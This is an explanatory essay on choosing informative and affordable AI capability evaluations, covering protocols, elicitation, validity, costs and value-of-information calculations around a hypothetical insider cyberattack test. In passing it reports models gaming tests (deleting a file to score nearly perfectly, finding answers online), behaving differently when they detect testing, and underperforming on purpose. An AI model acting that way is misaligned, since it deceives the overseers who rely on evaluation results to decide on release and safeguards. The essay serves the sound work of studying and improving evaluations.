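# Choosing AI capability evaluations that are informative and feasible

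## What is a capability evaluation, and what makes it informative?

A capability evaluation is a structured test of what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do. An evaluator gives the system a set of tasks, such as exam questions, programming problems or a simulated computer network to break into, and scores the results. Developers, governments and independent testers use the scores to decide whether to train, release or restrict a system. A propensity evaluation measures how likely a system is to behave in a certain way. For example, a model may be able to write malware but almost never do so unprompted. An uplift study is an experiment that compares how well people perform a task with and without the system's help.

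Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, work through a typical case. A decision maker must choose whether to allow the deployment of an AI system, and fears that it would let software developers with no security training attack the power plants or waterworks that employ them. Gekker and colleagues narrow this fear to something testable. Because the attackers are insiders, they hardly need skill at researching a target from outside, but they lack the ability to move from one machine to another inside the network while still running malicious code, known as lateral movement. Finally, Gekker and colleagues set a capability threshold, a level of ability, fixed in advance, at which the decision maker will act. Here, the system reaches the threshold if, in 10% of attempts, it writes code that moves through the network and does damage, for example by wiping a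 server.

Suppose the decision maker is the company that built the model, and it plans to release the model in a few weeks. The company would face much the same problem if the job were lawful and merely valuable. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI agent (a model that uses software tools over many steps) could build a simple iPhone app and get it through Apple's review.

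### The parts of a protocol

Turning such a question into a test takes a further set of choices, which together make up the evaluation protocol. For the insider attack, a protocol might look like this (the settings are invented for illustration):

| Choice | What it settles | A possible setting |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | The problems that the model attempts | 20 simulated company networks, each with a server to reach and wipe |
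| Model version | The exact model, with safeguards on or off | The release candidate, in a variant without training to refuse harmful requests |
| Scaffold | The software around the model that lets it use tools and work through many steps | A command line, file access and a loop that feeds error messages back |
| Token budget | The most text, counted in word fragments called tokens, that the model may read and write per attempt | 2 million tokens |
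| Runs | The number of attempts at each task | 5 |
| Scoring | What counts as success, and who or what judges it | An automatic check for a wiped server |
| Decision rule | Which result leads to which action | Restrict the release at a success rate of 10% or more |

A change in any of the first six rows can change the score. If a prompt suits a model badly, the score gives little information about what the model could do with a better prompt. Two hosting companies may also serve the same model with materially different capabilities, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union.

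Elicitation is the work of bringing out a model's full ability. Evaluators do this by rewriting prompts, supplying tools, allowing more computation, or fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on relevant tasks. They need to do this on different tasks from the ones they report, because settings tuned to the final test overstate what the model can do elsewhere. Readers need to know how much elicitation the evaluator did. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI capabilities, argues that anyone who reports a capability without describing the elicitation has really reported on a testing configuration.

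### Validity, precision and relevance to a decision

A result is informative only if the test measures the ability that the decision maker cares about. Researchers call this construct validity, which *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines as the degree to which a score provides evidence for claims about the thing of interest. It can be hard to achieve. Gekker and colleagues give the example of an evaluator who tests whether a model can discover new security flaws by giving it a program with a known flaw. The model can answer from memory if it saw the flaw in training, or it may find a description online. The evaluator can cut off internet access, but this makes the test less like the situation that caused the concern, because real attackers have internet access.

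An invalid evaluation can overstate or understate what a system can do. Gekker and colleagues describe a debugging test in which the system had to reproduce the contents of a file. It deleted the file, submitted an empty answer and earned a nearly perfect score. Kapoor and colleagues describe the opposite error, in which an agent that could do the task fails because it meets a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep software out) or a limit on how often it may contact a website. Models may also behave differently when something in the prompt reveals that they are being tested. Searching a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested cannot rule this out, because the model may detect the test without mentioning it.

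Many test designers have paid this problem little attention. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks (standard task sets with fixed scoring) from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences. Just over half of the papers (53.4%) presented any evidence of construct validity, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. The review covers academic work from 2018 to 2024, so its figures do not describe the tests that developers now run in private. However, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still lists the broader problem, the gap between laboratory results and real-world capability, as persistent.

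The measurement must also be precise. If the model succeeds in 7 of the 100 attempts in the protocol above, its measured rate is 7%, below the 10% threshold. But even if the attempts are independent, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to about 14%, so the true rate could easily be on either side of the threshold. The uncertainty is probably larger, because five attempts on the same network tend to succeed or fail together and so provide less information than five attempts on different networks. Only 16.0% of the benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

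More runs would narrow the interval but would not make the simulated networks more like a real waterworks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) treats construct validity as a property of the population quantity being estimated, so an evaluator with unlimited data could still estimate the wrong quantity.

An evaluation can inform a decision only if at least one possible result would lead to a different action. If a company would release a model with the same safeguards whatever the score, even a valid and precise test has no value for the release decision, though it may still be useful for science or for warning the public. A test's value of information is how much seeing the result before deciding is expected to improve the decision.

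The condition rules out many tests that are easy to run. A test that every recent model passes, or that every model fails, cannot separate a dangerous model from a safe one. In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) therefore ask that a test be sensitive (able to detect meaningful changes in performance) and specific (tied closely enough to the risk in question). Popular benchmarks can be far from specific enough. According to *Bench-2-CoP* (2025), six common benchmarks together contain 9,502 questions on handling several kinds of input, such as images and text, but only 31 on offensive cyber skills and none on evading human oversight or on AI research and development.

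Gekker and colleagues also insist that experts agree on the threshold while they design the test. If they wait until they have the score, they will argue about the threshold when the pressure to release is greatest. Both possible mistakes are harmful, since a missed capability may lead to a dangerous release, and a false alarm restricts a useful model and reduces trust in later warnings.

### Why success and failure are unequal evidence

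If the model wipes the server, the company knows that the model can do so, at least in that simulation. The company learns much less if the model fails, because the failure could be a false negative, meaning that the model has the ability but needed a better scaffold or a larger token budget to succeed.

A small calculation shows how much depends on false negatives. Let *p* be the probability, before the test, that the model has the ability, and let *β* be the chance that a model with the ability fails anyway. Assume for simplicity that a model without the ability always fails. A success then settles the matter. After a failure, the probability that the model has the ability is:

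*pβ* / (*pβ* + 1 − *p*)

If *p* is 30% and thorough elicitation gives a *β* of 20%, a failure lowers the probability to about 8%. With hasty elicitation and a *β* of 60%, a failure lowers it only to about 20%. If *β* is 100%, the company learns nothing from a failure, and the probability stays at 30%.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue in effect that nobody knows *β*. They say that a completed task sets a lower bound on a system's capability, but that tests cannot establish an upper bound because evaluators have no principled way to tell whether someone else could elicit more. Further training, a new scaffold or a new way of interacting with the model might turn failure into success. A model that narrowly fails at each part of a dangerous job might also pick up the missing skill from material it reads during the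 task.

Their main example comes from cybersecurity. On CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark for finding and exploiting software flaws, GPT-4 Turbo initially exploited only 5% of buffer overflows, a common class of flaw. With a different scaffold, supplied by Project Naptime, the same model exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% when it had several. A company with a threshold between 5% and 71% would have drawn the wrong conclusion from the first test.

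Barnett and Thiergart think the problem is worse for some risks than for others. For human misuse, evaluators only need to be better than attackers at eliciting dangerous abilities. This is possible in principle if evaluators have tools that attackers lack, such as fine-tuning access or a model without safeguards, but Barnett and Thiergart thought in 2024 that evaluators were not meeting this standard. The standard is far higher for the risk that an AI system pursues its own aims, because the system might use abilities that no evaluator managed to elicit, or might underperform on purpose.

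This 2024 argument concerns tests that infer ability from observed behaviour, and its example is a model from that period. Scepticism about such tests persisted a year later, when *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) judged that existing tests were generally not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability.

Mougan and colleagues are more hopeful about what a failure can show, because a model that fails convincingly on a simplified version of a job is unlikely to manage the real one. HonestCyberEval, a test they discuss, points the model to the sections of code that contain the planted flaws. A real attacker gets no such help, so failure on the test is informative, while success is only a weak sign of danger. Mougan and colleagues treat the test as a screen, a cheap first test whose result decides whether evaluators go on to more demanding ones.

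The two positions are largely compatible. An easier task addresses the risk that the test was harder than the real job, but not the risk that the scaffold was poor. A rule-out result, one strong enough to conclude that a model lacks a capability, therefore needs tasks no harder than the real job and elicitation at least as good as an attacker could achieve. Barnett and Thiergart seem right that no amount of this work can prove the capability is absent. A company with a release date usually has to settle for a remaining probability low enough to act on, and evidence can support a lower estimate of *β* even if nobody can measure it exactly.

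When a model succeeds, the evaluator also has to check that it solved the task and did not find the answer in its training data or cheat the scoring. A single success shows only that something is possible. The agent that Kapoor and colleagues tested got its app into the App Store, with one avoidable human intervention after it forgot where it had stored some login details. That was early warning of an ability that may soon be widespread, but one run cannot show how often the agent would succeed. The company needs to know that rate to apply a threshold such as success in 10% of attempts.

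### What limits an evaluation

Few teams can run the test that would inform them best. Realistic tasks cost money for computing and for the experts who write and grade them, and people with the right skills are scarce. Time is often short too. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* names rigorous testing on tight timelines, particularly before a release, as a key challenge. Outside evaluators depend on the developer for access, and Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, report that many can only send queries and read the replies. Some experiments are ruled out by law or ethics, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes comprehensive studies of AI's effect on actual weapons development as rare, expensive, and legally and ethically constrained.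 A team that holds an unreleased model without safeguards also has to guard it against theft. Evaluators therefore make changes such as reducing the token budget or using a proxy task, a cheaper or safer task that stands in for the ability of real concern. Each such change is a relaxation, which makes the design feasible by replacing a measurement with an assumption. In the insider case, the company uses 20 simulated networks and assumes that they are similar enough to a real waterworks.

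## What does an evaluation cost in money, time and people?

Building the 20 simulated networks would probably cost the company more than running its model on them. Some costs of an evaluation fall once: writing the tasks, checking that a person can solve them and building the scoring. Others return with every model, such as adapting the scaffold, paying for computation and reading the transcripts (the step-by-step records of what an agent did). If *F* is the one-off cost, *V* the cost per model and *M* the number of models that take the same test, the average cost of testing one model is:

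*F*/*M* + *V*

The table's cost for the insider test uses an invented rate of $100 an hour for skilled staff. It assumes that the model uses its full 2 million tokens on each of 100 attempts, with nine input tokens for every output token. The token prices are list prices from September 2025, as recorded in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025).

| Item | When the cost falls | Assumption | Cost |
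|---|---|---|---|
| Building 20 networks with automatic scoring | Once | One working week each | $80,000 |
| Checking that people can solve the tasks | Once | One expert spends a day on each network | $16,000 |
| Setup and elicitation | For every model | Two engineers for a week | $8,000 |
| Computation | For every model | 200 million tokens | $425 with GPT-5, $4,200 with Claude Opus 4.1 |
| Reading transcripts | For every model | Half an hour per attempt | $5,000 |

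A company that tests a single model pays roughly $110,000. If it tests ten, the average falls to between $23,000 and $27,000 per model. Computation makes up 3% to 24% of the recurring cost, yet most published cost figures cover only computation and sometimes automated grading.

The one-off costs are largely expert labour. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) asks agents to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. Its developers spent several weeks per paper writing a detailed marking scheme with one of the paper's original authors. Grading one attempt by hand could take an expert tens of hours, so they built an automated judge, then graded attempts at five papers by hand to measure its accuracy. A judge built on OpenAI's o3-mini cost $66 per attempt and scored 0.83 on a 0-to-1 measure of agreement with the human grades. A judge built on the larger o1 cost $830 per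 attempt and scored 0.84.

Tasks also need maintenance. In January 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI agents, revised the software tasks behind results it had first published ten months earlier. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, generally because a description was confusing, the scoring contained errors or a model could easily cheat.

Skipping transcript review saves staff time but can waste the other time and money spent on an evaluation. Kapoor and colleagues used a language model to search their transcripts for cheating and errors, and checked a sample of its findings by hand. They found that one customer-service scaffold contained examples from the test, and had to discard results they had already paid for.

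Money can shorten some of the waiting. Kapoor and colleagues cut the time for their evaluations from weeks to hours by running hundreds of virtual machines at once. The 1,755 attempts in *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* (2026) took about 369 hours of agent time, or 15 days if run one after another. Other delays are harder to shorten with money. Starace and colleagues gave their human participants, who worked part-time, four weeks. They also could not finish testing Claude 3.7 Sonnet because Anthropic limited how fast they could query it.

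### What the public figures buy

The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* compares agents on nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts with nine models, an average of $1.84 per attempt. According to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), a community article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, this paid for only one run of each combination, and eight runs of each would cost about $320,000.

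The $320,000 figure is $40,000 multiplied by eight, and applies only to this collection of benchmarks. Repetition can be much cheaper. In *Beneath the Surface* (2026), eight attempts at every task in one of two smaller benchmarks cost between $455 and $860 per agent.

The benchmark and the model both greatly affect the price. In the leaderboard paper, runs cost an average of $13 on the cheapest benchmark, a set of scientific data-analysis tasks, and over $450 on the most expensive, Online Mind2Web, which tests web browsing. Kapoor and colleagues did not run Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web, because they expected that to cost about $20,000. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of running one agent on eight of the leaderboard's benchmarks at roughly $800.

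The highest figure for one run of GAIA, a set of questions that call for web search and reasoning, is $2,829, from the live leaderboard in April 2026. The cheapest GAIA run there cost $7.80. The most expensive run used OpenAI's o3 in a general-purpose scaffold and answered 28.5% of the questions correctly, while another agent reached 57.6% for $1,686. The 2025 paper does not cover the o3 run because Kapoor and colleagues had tried the general-purpose scaffold only on three other benchmarks.

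Evaluating one agent on PaperBench is usually said to cost about $9,500. Starace and colleagues estimated $400 in fees for o1 to work on one paper for 12 hours, or $8,000 for 20 papers. Grading costs $66 per paper, which brings the total to $9,320. Renting the graphics processors would add about $360 at the article's rate of $1.50 an hour. These figures cover one attempt per paper. Starace and colleagues made three attempts per paper in their main experiment, which would cost about $28,000 in fees. They also released PaperBench Code-Dev, a lighter version that does not run the code.

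The scaffold can affect an evaluation's cost as much as the model does. On Online Mind2Web, Claude Sonnet 4 in one scaffold cost $1,577 and completed 40% of the tasks, while GPT-5 in another cost $171 and completed 42%. Because the models also differed, it is unclear how much of the ninefold difference in cost came from the scaffold. The Hugging Face article also cites Exgentic, a $22,000 comparison of agent configurations that found a 33-fold spread in cost on identical tasks, and attributes the spread mainly to scaffolds.

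A cheaper scaffold may not measure the same ability, however. In *GameLogicBench* (2026), a test of game programming, one model solved between 26% and 44% of the tasks depending on which of three scaffolds it used. Nor does a higher bill indicate a better scaffold. Across the nine model-and-scaffold pairs in *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization*, the correlation between cost and score was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero. (Giving the same agent a larger token budget is a different matter, and often does raise its score.)

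### Why human baselines are scarce

A human baseline measures how people perform on the same tasks. The insider test needs only a cheap check that the tasks are solvable, because its threshold is a success rate. METR needs a much more extensive baseline because it reports a model's time horizon. This is the task length, measured by how long skilled people take, at which the model succeeds with a given probability, usually 50%.

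Long tasks make human baselines expensive. In the original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR obtained 286 successful baselines from about 460 attempts, a success rate of 62%. At that rate, three successes on an eight-hour task take about five attempts, or 39 hours of work. At $100 an hour, wages for 31 such tasks would come to about $120,000, and probably more, because people are likely to fail more often on longer tasks. A METR researcher said baselining had cost over $150,000, in a comment on the blog post *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*. It is also hard to persuade programmers to spend days working without the AI tools they now normally use.

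The January 2026 revision raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 and estimated the rest. In the older set, it had measured them for six of the 14.

Even the measured times are open to dispute. The contributor points out that participants could abandon a task, that METR mostly stopped them after eight hours, and that only successful attempts counted towards the average. Suppose half of all experts need six hours for a task and the other half need 12. The cut-off excludes the slower half, so the recorded time is six hours, although the geometric mean (the kind of average METR uses) for all the experts would be about 8.5. METR, by contrast, says on its tracker page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that its times are probably too long, because participants know less about the task than a professional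 doing similar work in their own job. Both could be right, and it is difficult to tell which error is larger without more baselines on long tasks.

The expense also affects which tasks evaluators create. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's explanation that very few of its tasks penalise a single mistake, partly to keep down the cost of baselines. An attacker who sets off an alarm in a real waterworks may not get another try, so a test without such penalties could overstate the danger.

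### Falling prices and rising bills

Cottier (2025) explains in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* that reasoning models do better the more computation they use, which makes it expensive to find out what a new model can do. Cottier guesses that thorough and timely testing might cost on the order of millions of dollars a year. But the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls between ninefold and 900-fold a year, so evaluators who test only what is affordable today may miss an ability that many people will soon be able to afford.

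Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, measured both trends. They calculated what it cost to run each model on a benchmark by multiplying the tokens it used by the lowest available price, with price data from April 2024 to November 2025. They then fitted this equation to the models that offered the best score for their price:

log(price) = *β*₀ + *β*₁ · logit(score) + *β*₂ · *t*

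Here *t* is time in years, and the logit, ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)) for a score *s*, stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The coefficient *β*₂ measures how the price of a fixed score changes over time. The price fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and by a factor of 11.7 a year on competition mathematics. The estimate for SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix, was 4.7, but it is based on only 13 data points, and its 90% confidence interval (0.7 to 32) includes 1, which would mean no change in price.

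Over the same period, the cost of running the model that scored best at the time on these benchmarks rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year. The trends are compatible because newer models use far more computation to achieve a higher score. If a unit of computation becomes ten times cheaper but the next improvement needs 100 times as much computation, the total cost rises tenfold.

Gundlach and colleagues' estimates are well below most of Cottier's range. The estimates cover the whole cost of a benchmark run, including the extra tokens that reasoning models produce, and exclude the steep price falls of 2023. They still support his main point. An attack that costs $1,000 in computation today would cost $100 to $200 after a year and $10 to $40 after two. For the insider test, a budget based on what a disgruntled developer could spend this month may therefore be too low if the decision has to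 hold for two years.

The saving comes mostly from new models, since companies seldom cut the price of an existing one, although o3 became 80% cheaper. Falling prices therefore matter less to a company deciding about its own release than to a government preparing for what every developer's models will be able to do.

### Who can afford to test

The Hugging Face article says that academic groups, AI safety institutes and journalists now run out of money before they reach the limits of their technical ability. It estimates that running six models three times each on a benchmark like PaperBench would cost more than $150,000. Gundlach and colleagues raise a similar concern about universities, and note that the private firms that have taken over much of this work publish only part of their data. The leaderboard relied on grants and on free credits from OpenAI, whose models it tests.

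This seems right for repeated runs of the hardest benchmarks, but too broad as a general claim. Many university groups could afford $800 to run one agent on eight benchmarks, or the several hundred dollars that *EarlyEval* (2026) reports for one pass of SWE-bench Verified. The article's own example of large-scale testing is the UK AI Security Institute, which ran agents for millions of steps, so at least one government body can afford it.

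Computing costs give developers of the largest models little reason to skip evaluations. The article estimates that training such a model costs $50 million to $100 million and describes the cost of evaluation as negligible by comparison. A PaperBench run costs less than 0.02% as much as training, and even the hypothetical $320,000 leaderboard costs less than 1%. Staff and time before release are more likely to limit these companies' testing. The comparison does not apply to small or specialised models. In The Well, a benchmark for models that simulate physical systems, evaluating one new design takes 80 training runs of 12 hours each.

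Sharing results would help outsiders most. A developer, a university group, an auditor and a journalist may each pay to run the same model on the same benchmark because the others published only a final score. If they released the result, settings and transcript of every attempt, later researchers could reuse them. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, for example, analysed 242 leaderboard runs, worth about $46,000, that Kapoor and colleagues had already made public. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* claims that using each expensive result twice would save more than all the methods for shortening benchmarks combined. This is doubtful, because using a result twice only halves its cost per use, while by the same article's figures those methods cut the cost of agent tests by a factor of 2 to 3.5 and of simpler tests by 100 or more.

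Sharing also helps little when a company is testing an unreleased model, because nobody else has results for it. The company can borrow tasks and scoring, which lowers *F*, but it still has to pay *V*. Public answers can also spoil a test. Kapoor and colleagues caught agents finding the answers online in eight cases on one benchmark. For dangerous capabilities, sharing a transcript of a successful attack may help the next attacker.

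## How much is an evaluation's result worth to a decision?

An evaluation is worth running if its value of information exceeds its cost, including the cost of delay. That value is the expected loss of the best action without the test, minus the expected loss when the action may depend on the result:

*VOI* = minₐ E[*L*(*a*)] − Eᵣ[minₐ E[*L*(*a*) | *r*]]

Here *a* is an action, such as releasing a model or adding safeguards. The loss from that action is *L*(*a*), the test's result is *r*, and E is an average weighted by probability. In the first term, the decision maker has to choose one action for every case, while in the second they choose the best action after seeing the result.

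*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) defines the value of a result by the performance of an ideal user, who updates their beliefs correctly and then takes the best action. This value is therefore an upper limit on what a real decision maker can expect to gain from the result. It cannot fall below zero, because a sensible decision maker can always ignore the result.

### A worked example

Suppose the company in the insider case thinks there is a 10% chance that its model is dangerous, meaning the model has crossed the capability threshold. The company loses 100 if it releases a dangerous model without safeguards. Safeguards prevent that loss completely, but the company loses 8 by using them, whether or not the model is dangerous. These numbers are hypothetical.

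Without a test, the company's expected loss from releasing the model without safeguards is 10% × 100 = 10. Safeguards cost 8, so the company adds them. With a perfect test, it would pay for safeguards only in the 10% of cases where the model is dangerous, for an expected cost of 10% × 8 = 0.8. The perfect test is therefore worth 8 − 0.8 = 7.2. The company can reject any test that costs more than 7.2, however accurate it is.

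Now take a test that catches 95% of dangerous models and clears 90% of safe ones:

- It raises an alarm in 18.5% of cases: 9.5% are dangerous models (10% × 95%) and 9% are safe ones (90% × 10%). Safeguards in these cases cost 18.5% × 8 = 1.48.
- It misses a dangerous model in 0.5% of cases (10% × 5%), which adds 0.5% × 100 = 0.5.
- The expected loss with the test is 1.98, so the test is worth 8 − 1.98 = 6.02.

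This calculation assumes that the company adds safeguards after an alarm and releases without them after a clear result. Safeguards cost 8% as much as the loss they prevent, so they are worthwhile whenever the chance of danger is above 8%. After an alarm it is 51%, and after a clear result it is 0.6%, so both actions make sense. The same steps give the value of weaker tests:

| Dangerous models caught | Safe models cleared | Chance of an alarm | Chance of danger after a clear result | Expected loss with the test | Value |
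|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 10% | 0% | 0.80 | 7.20 |
| 95% | 90% | 18.5% | 0.6% | 1.98 | 6.02 |
| 70% | 90% | 16% | 3.6% | 4.28 | 3.72 |
| 20% | 90% | 11% | 9.0% | 8.00 | 0 |

The test that catches 20% is worth nothing because even an all-clear result leaves a 9% chance of danger, so the company would still add safeguards. If it trusted the all-clear and released without them, its expected loss would rise to 8.88.

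For tests that clear 90% of safe models, the value falls to zero at a catch rate of about 30%. Above that, each ten percentage points adds 0.92, so better elicitation that raised the catch rate from 70% to 95% would be worth 2.30. To decide whether a cheap test is worth running, the company only needs to be confident that the catch rate is comfortably above 30%.

The catch rate also depends on how dangerous the model is. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, place danger on a single scale and give a set of tests a sensitivity *s*(*u*), the rate at which it detects abilities at level *u*. If the threshold is at level *c* and the model is really at level *y*, the chance of detecting that it has crossed is:

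1 − exp(−∫ *s*(*u*) d*u*), with the integral running from *c* to *y*

If a test's sensitivity is constant and it catches 95% of models one unit past the threshold, it catches about 70% of those 0.4 units past it and 20% of those 0.07 units past it. So the three imperfect tests in the table could be the same test applied to different models. Real abilities do not fit neatly on one scale, and Bova and colleagues expect sensitivity to be hard to measure. But a company whose model is probably near the threshold should not rely on a catch rate estimated from much stronger models.

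### How the prior changes the value

A test is usually worth most when the company is close to indifferent between its options. In this example that happens at a prior of 8%.

| Prior chance of danger | Best action without a test | Perfect test | Catches 95% | Catches 70% | Catches 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Release | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | Release | 4.60 | 3.61 | 2.46 | 0.16 |
| 8% | Either | 7.36 | 6.26 | 4.42 | 0.74 |
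| 10% | Safeguards | 7.20 | 6.02 | 3.72 | 0 |
| 20% | Safeguards | 6.40 | 4.84 | 0.24 | 0 |
| 50% | Safeguards | 4.00 | 1.30 | 0 | 0 |

At a prior of 5%, even the weakest test has a little value. Without the test, the company would release. An alarm raises the chance of danger to 9.5%, which is high enough for the company to decide against releasing.

Doctors face the same choice when they can treat a patient at once, send them home or test first. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* describes two thresholds that Pauker and Kassirer set for the prior probability of disease. Below the testing threshold, a doctor should neither test nor treat, and above the test-treatment threshold, the doctor should treat without testing. For the test that catches 95% of dangerous models, the equivalent thresholds are priors of 0.9% and 61%. For the test that catches 70%, they are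 1.2% and 21%, so a company that thinks its model is 30% likely to be dangerous should add safeguards without running that test.

### Price and delay

These values don't include the test's price. Health economists subtract it, and *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* calls the result the expected net benefit of sampling. If one unit in the example is $1 million, the insider test costs about 0.11 units for a single model, and both the 95% and the 70% version would be worth much more than that.

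Delay matters more. Suppose each week of delay costs the company $1 million, and the 95% version would delay the release by three weeks. Its net value falls to 6.02 − 0.11 − 3 = $2.91 million. An equally priced version that catches 70% and finishes before the planned release has a net value of $3.61 million. The company should choose the weaker test unless it can cut the stronger one's delay to less than about 2.3 weeks.

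Hagiwara, Paoli and colleagues (2022), in *A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs*, make the same comparison for chemical safety. They imagine a chemical to which 350 million people are exposed, whose toxicity is uncertain by a factor of ten million. One test takes a year, costs $5,000 and narrows the uncertainty to a factor of 10,000. The other takes five years, costs $5 million and narrows it to a factor of 100. If results were immediate, the quick test would be worth $31.4 billion and the slow one $36.7 billion to a regulator that wants to keep risk below a fixed target. With the delay included, the quick test is worth $28.9 billion and the slow one $23.1 billion. However, the slow test is worth more when the regulator starts with a better idea of the toxicity.

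The comparison with AI is limited because people keep breathing or swallowing a chemical while the regulator waits, whereas an unreleased model does not reach the public. Delaying a release reduces the company's revenue and keeps a useful product from its customers, but it may protect everyone else. The argument for quick tests is therefore strongest for models already in use, including by the company's own staff.

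### Three ways to frame the choice

The formula needs a list of actions, an estimate of the loss from each, and a definition of "dangerous". Gekker and colleagues at the security company Irregular (then called Pattern Labs) get these by starting with the decision, then identifying the threat, the critical ability, and the threshold, in that order, as in the insider case.

Each step removes tests that could not affect the decision. If the decision maker is responsible for one state for one year, and that state has no nuclear plants, nobody needs to test for attacks on nuclear plants. The evaluator also has to ask whether the result will settle the decision or whether experts will weigh it with other evidence. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, important release decisions rely only partly on evaluations. The prior in the formula should therefore already reflect the other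 evidence.

The framework also distinguishes a model's absolute risk from its marginal risk, which is the harm it adds to what attackers could do without it. If an insider with existing tools could already cause 60 of the 100 units of damage, an unprotected release adds only 40, and the 95% test is worth 2.32 instead of 6.02.

How an evaluation should be scored also depends on the threat. Only a completed attack counts if the concern is an AI system that attacks on its own, but a model that helps a human attacker may be dangerous if it succeeds at separate steps, even when it never finishes the attack. In Irregular's *Best Practices for Evaluations and Evaluation Suites*, Gekker and colleagues recommend recording checkpoints on the way to success, since these give more information than a pass or a fail. They base this advice on practitioners' experience and say that experiments to validate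 their guidelines would be valuable future work.

Running the test can itself do harm. Gupta, Hullman and Subramonyam (2024), in *A Conceptual Framework for Ethical Evaluation of Machine Learning Systems*, propose choosing the evaluation that maximises:

E[information gain] − Σ *wⱼ* E[*harmⱼ*] − E[cost]

Each *harmⱼ* is a kind of harm the evaluation may cause, such as a loss of privacy, and *wⱼ* is the weight the team gives it. Their examples include fatal crashes during tests of Tesla's Autopilot on public roads, and people having to read disturbing material to label a model's output. In the insider case, malicious code might escape from the simulation, and a 1% chance of damage worth 100 would lower the test's value by 1.

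Information gain and harm have no common unit, so Gupta and colleagues suggest replacing information gain with the benefit of the best action after the test, compared with taking no action. This baseline can overstate a test's value. If "no action" means an unprotected release, the 95% test appears to be worth 8.02 and the useless 20% test 2. The extra 2 comes from adding safeguards, which the company could do without any test, so the right baseline is the best action available without the test.

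Game theorists can also judge a tool by how much it lowers the cost of reaching a good outcome. By that standard, evaluation is an alternative to penalties, insurance, reputation and binding promises, though it may also make some of them cheaper to use. Suppose a regulator will accept at most a 0.5% chance that a company releases a dangerous model without safeguards. The company could meet this limit by adding safeguards to every model, at a cost of 8 each. If it uses the 95% test, it needs safeguards only after an alarm, so the average cost per model is 1.48 plus the price of testing.

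Unlike the basic formula, this approach accounts for the fact that developers who expect a test may behave differently. If expecting a test leads them to build safer models, and the prior falls from 10% to 5%, the expected loss with the 95% test falls from 1.98 to 1.39. A regulator that looked only at the new prior would value the test at 3.61, down from 6.02, and might cut it, which would give developers less reason to be careful.

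The catch rate can also fall, because a model may recognise the insider test and fail on purpose. If it falls below about 30%, the test is worthless. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* that evaluations must allow for AI systems that understand their situation and reason strategically.

### When people dispute the numbers

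One objection is that nobody knows the prior or the losses. Doctors have not solved this problem even for familiar diseases. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* reports no consensus on how to set the probability of disease above which doctors should treat, and notes that doctors and patients weigh the risks differently. Gupta and colleagues accept that such value judgements are unavoidable and recommend working out what follows from several of them.

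This kind of sensitivity analysis often shows whether to test even when the exact numbers are uncertain. If one expert puts the prior at 5% and another at 20%, the 95% test is worth at least 3.61 across that range, so both should want it at a price of 0.11. Their disagreement matters more for the 70% test, whose value varies from 0.24 to 4.42 over the same range.

A larger potential loss can make a test less valuable. If a dangerous release would cause a loss of 1,000 instead of 100, the value of the 95% test falls from 6.02 to 1.52, and above a loss of about 1,300 it is zero. The company would then add safeguards even if the test found no danger, because the expected loss from a 0.6% chance of being wrong would exceed the cost of the safeguards. So a fairly good test may not justify removing a precaution against the most severe risks. It may still help if the safeguards are imperfect and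 an alarm would lead to something stronger, such as cancelling the release.

A team can sometimes rank tests without specifying a prior or losses. *One if by Land, Two if by Sea* (2026) traces the formal study of the value of information at least to the statistician David Blackwell's work on comparing experiments. Blackwell showed that if adding random noise to one test's results can reproduce another test, the first is at least as valuable for every decision. The 95% test is more valuable than the 70% test in this sense because it catches more dangerous models with the same rate of false alarms.

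Blackwell's ranking cannot order every pair of tests. A test that catches 99% of dangerous models but clears only 70% of safe ones is worth 4.95 at a prior of 10%, which is less than the 95% test, but it is worth more above a prior of about 30%. The ranking also ignores price and delay, so a team still needs rough numbers when the better test costs more or takes longer.

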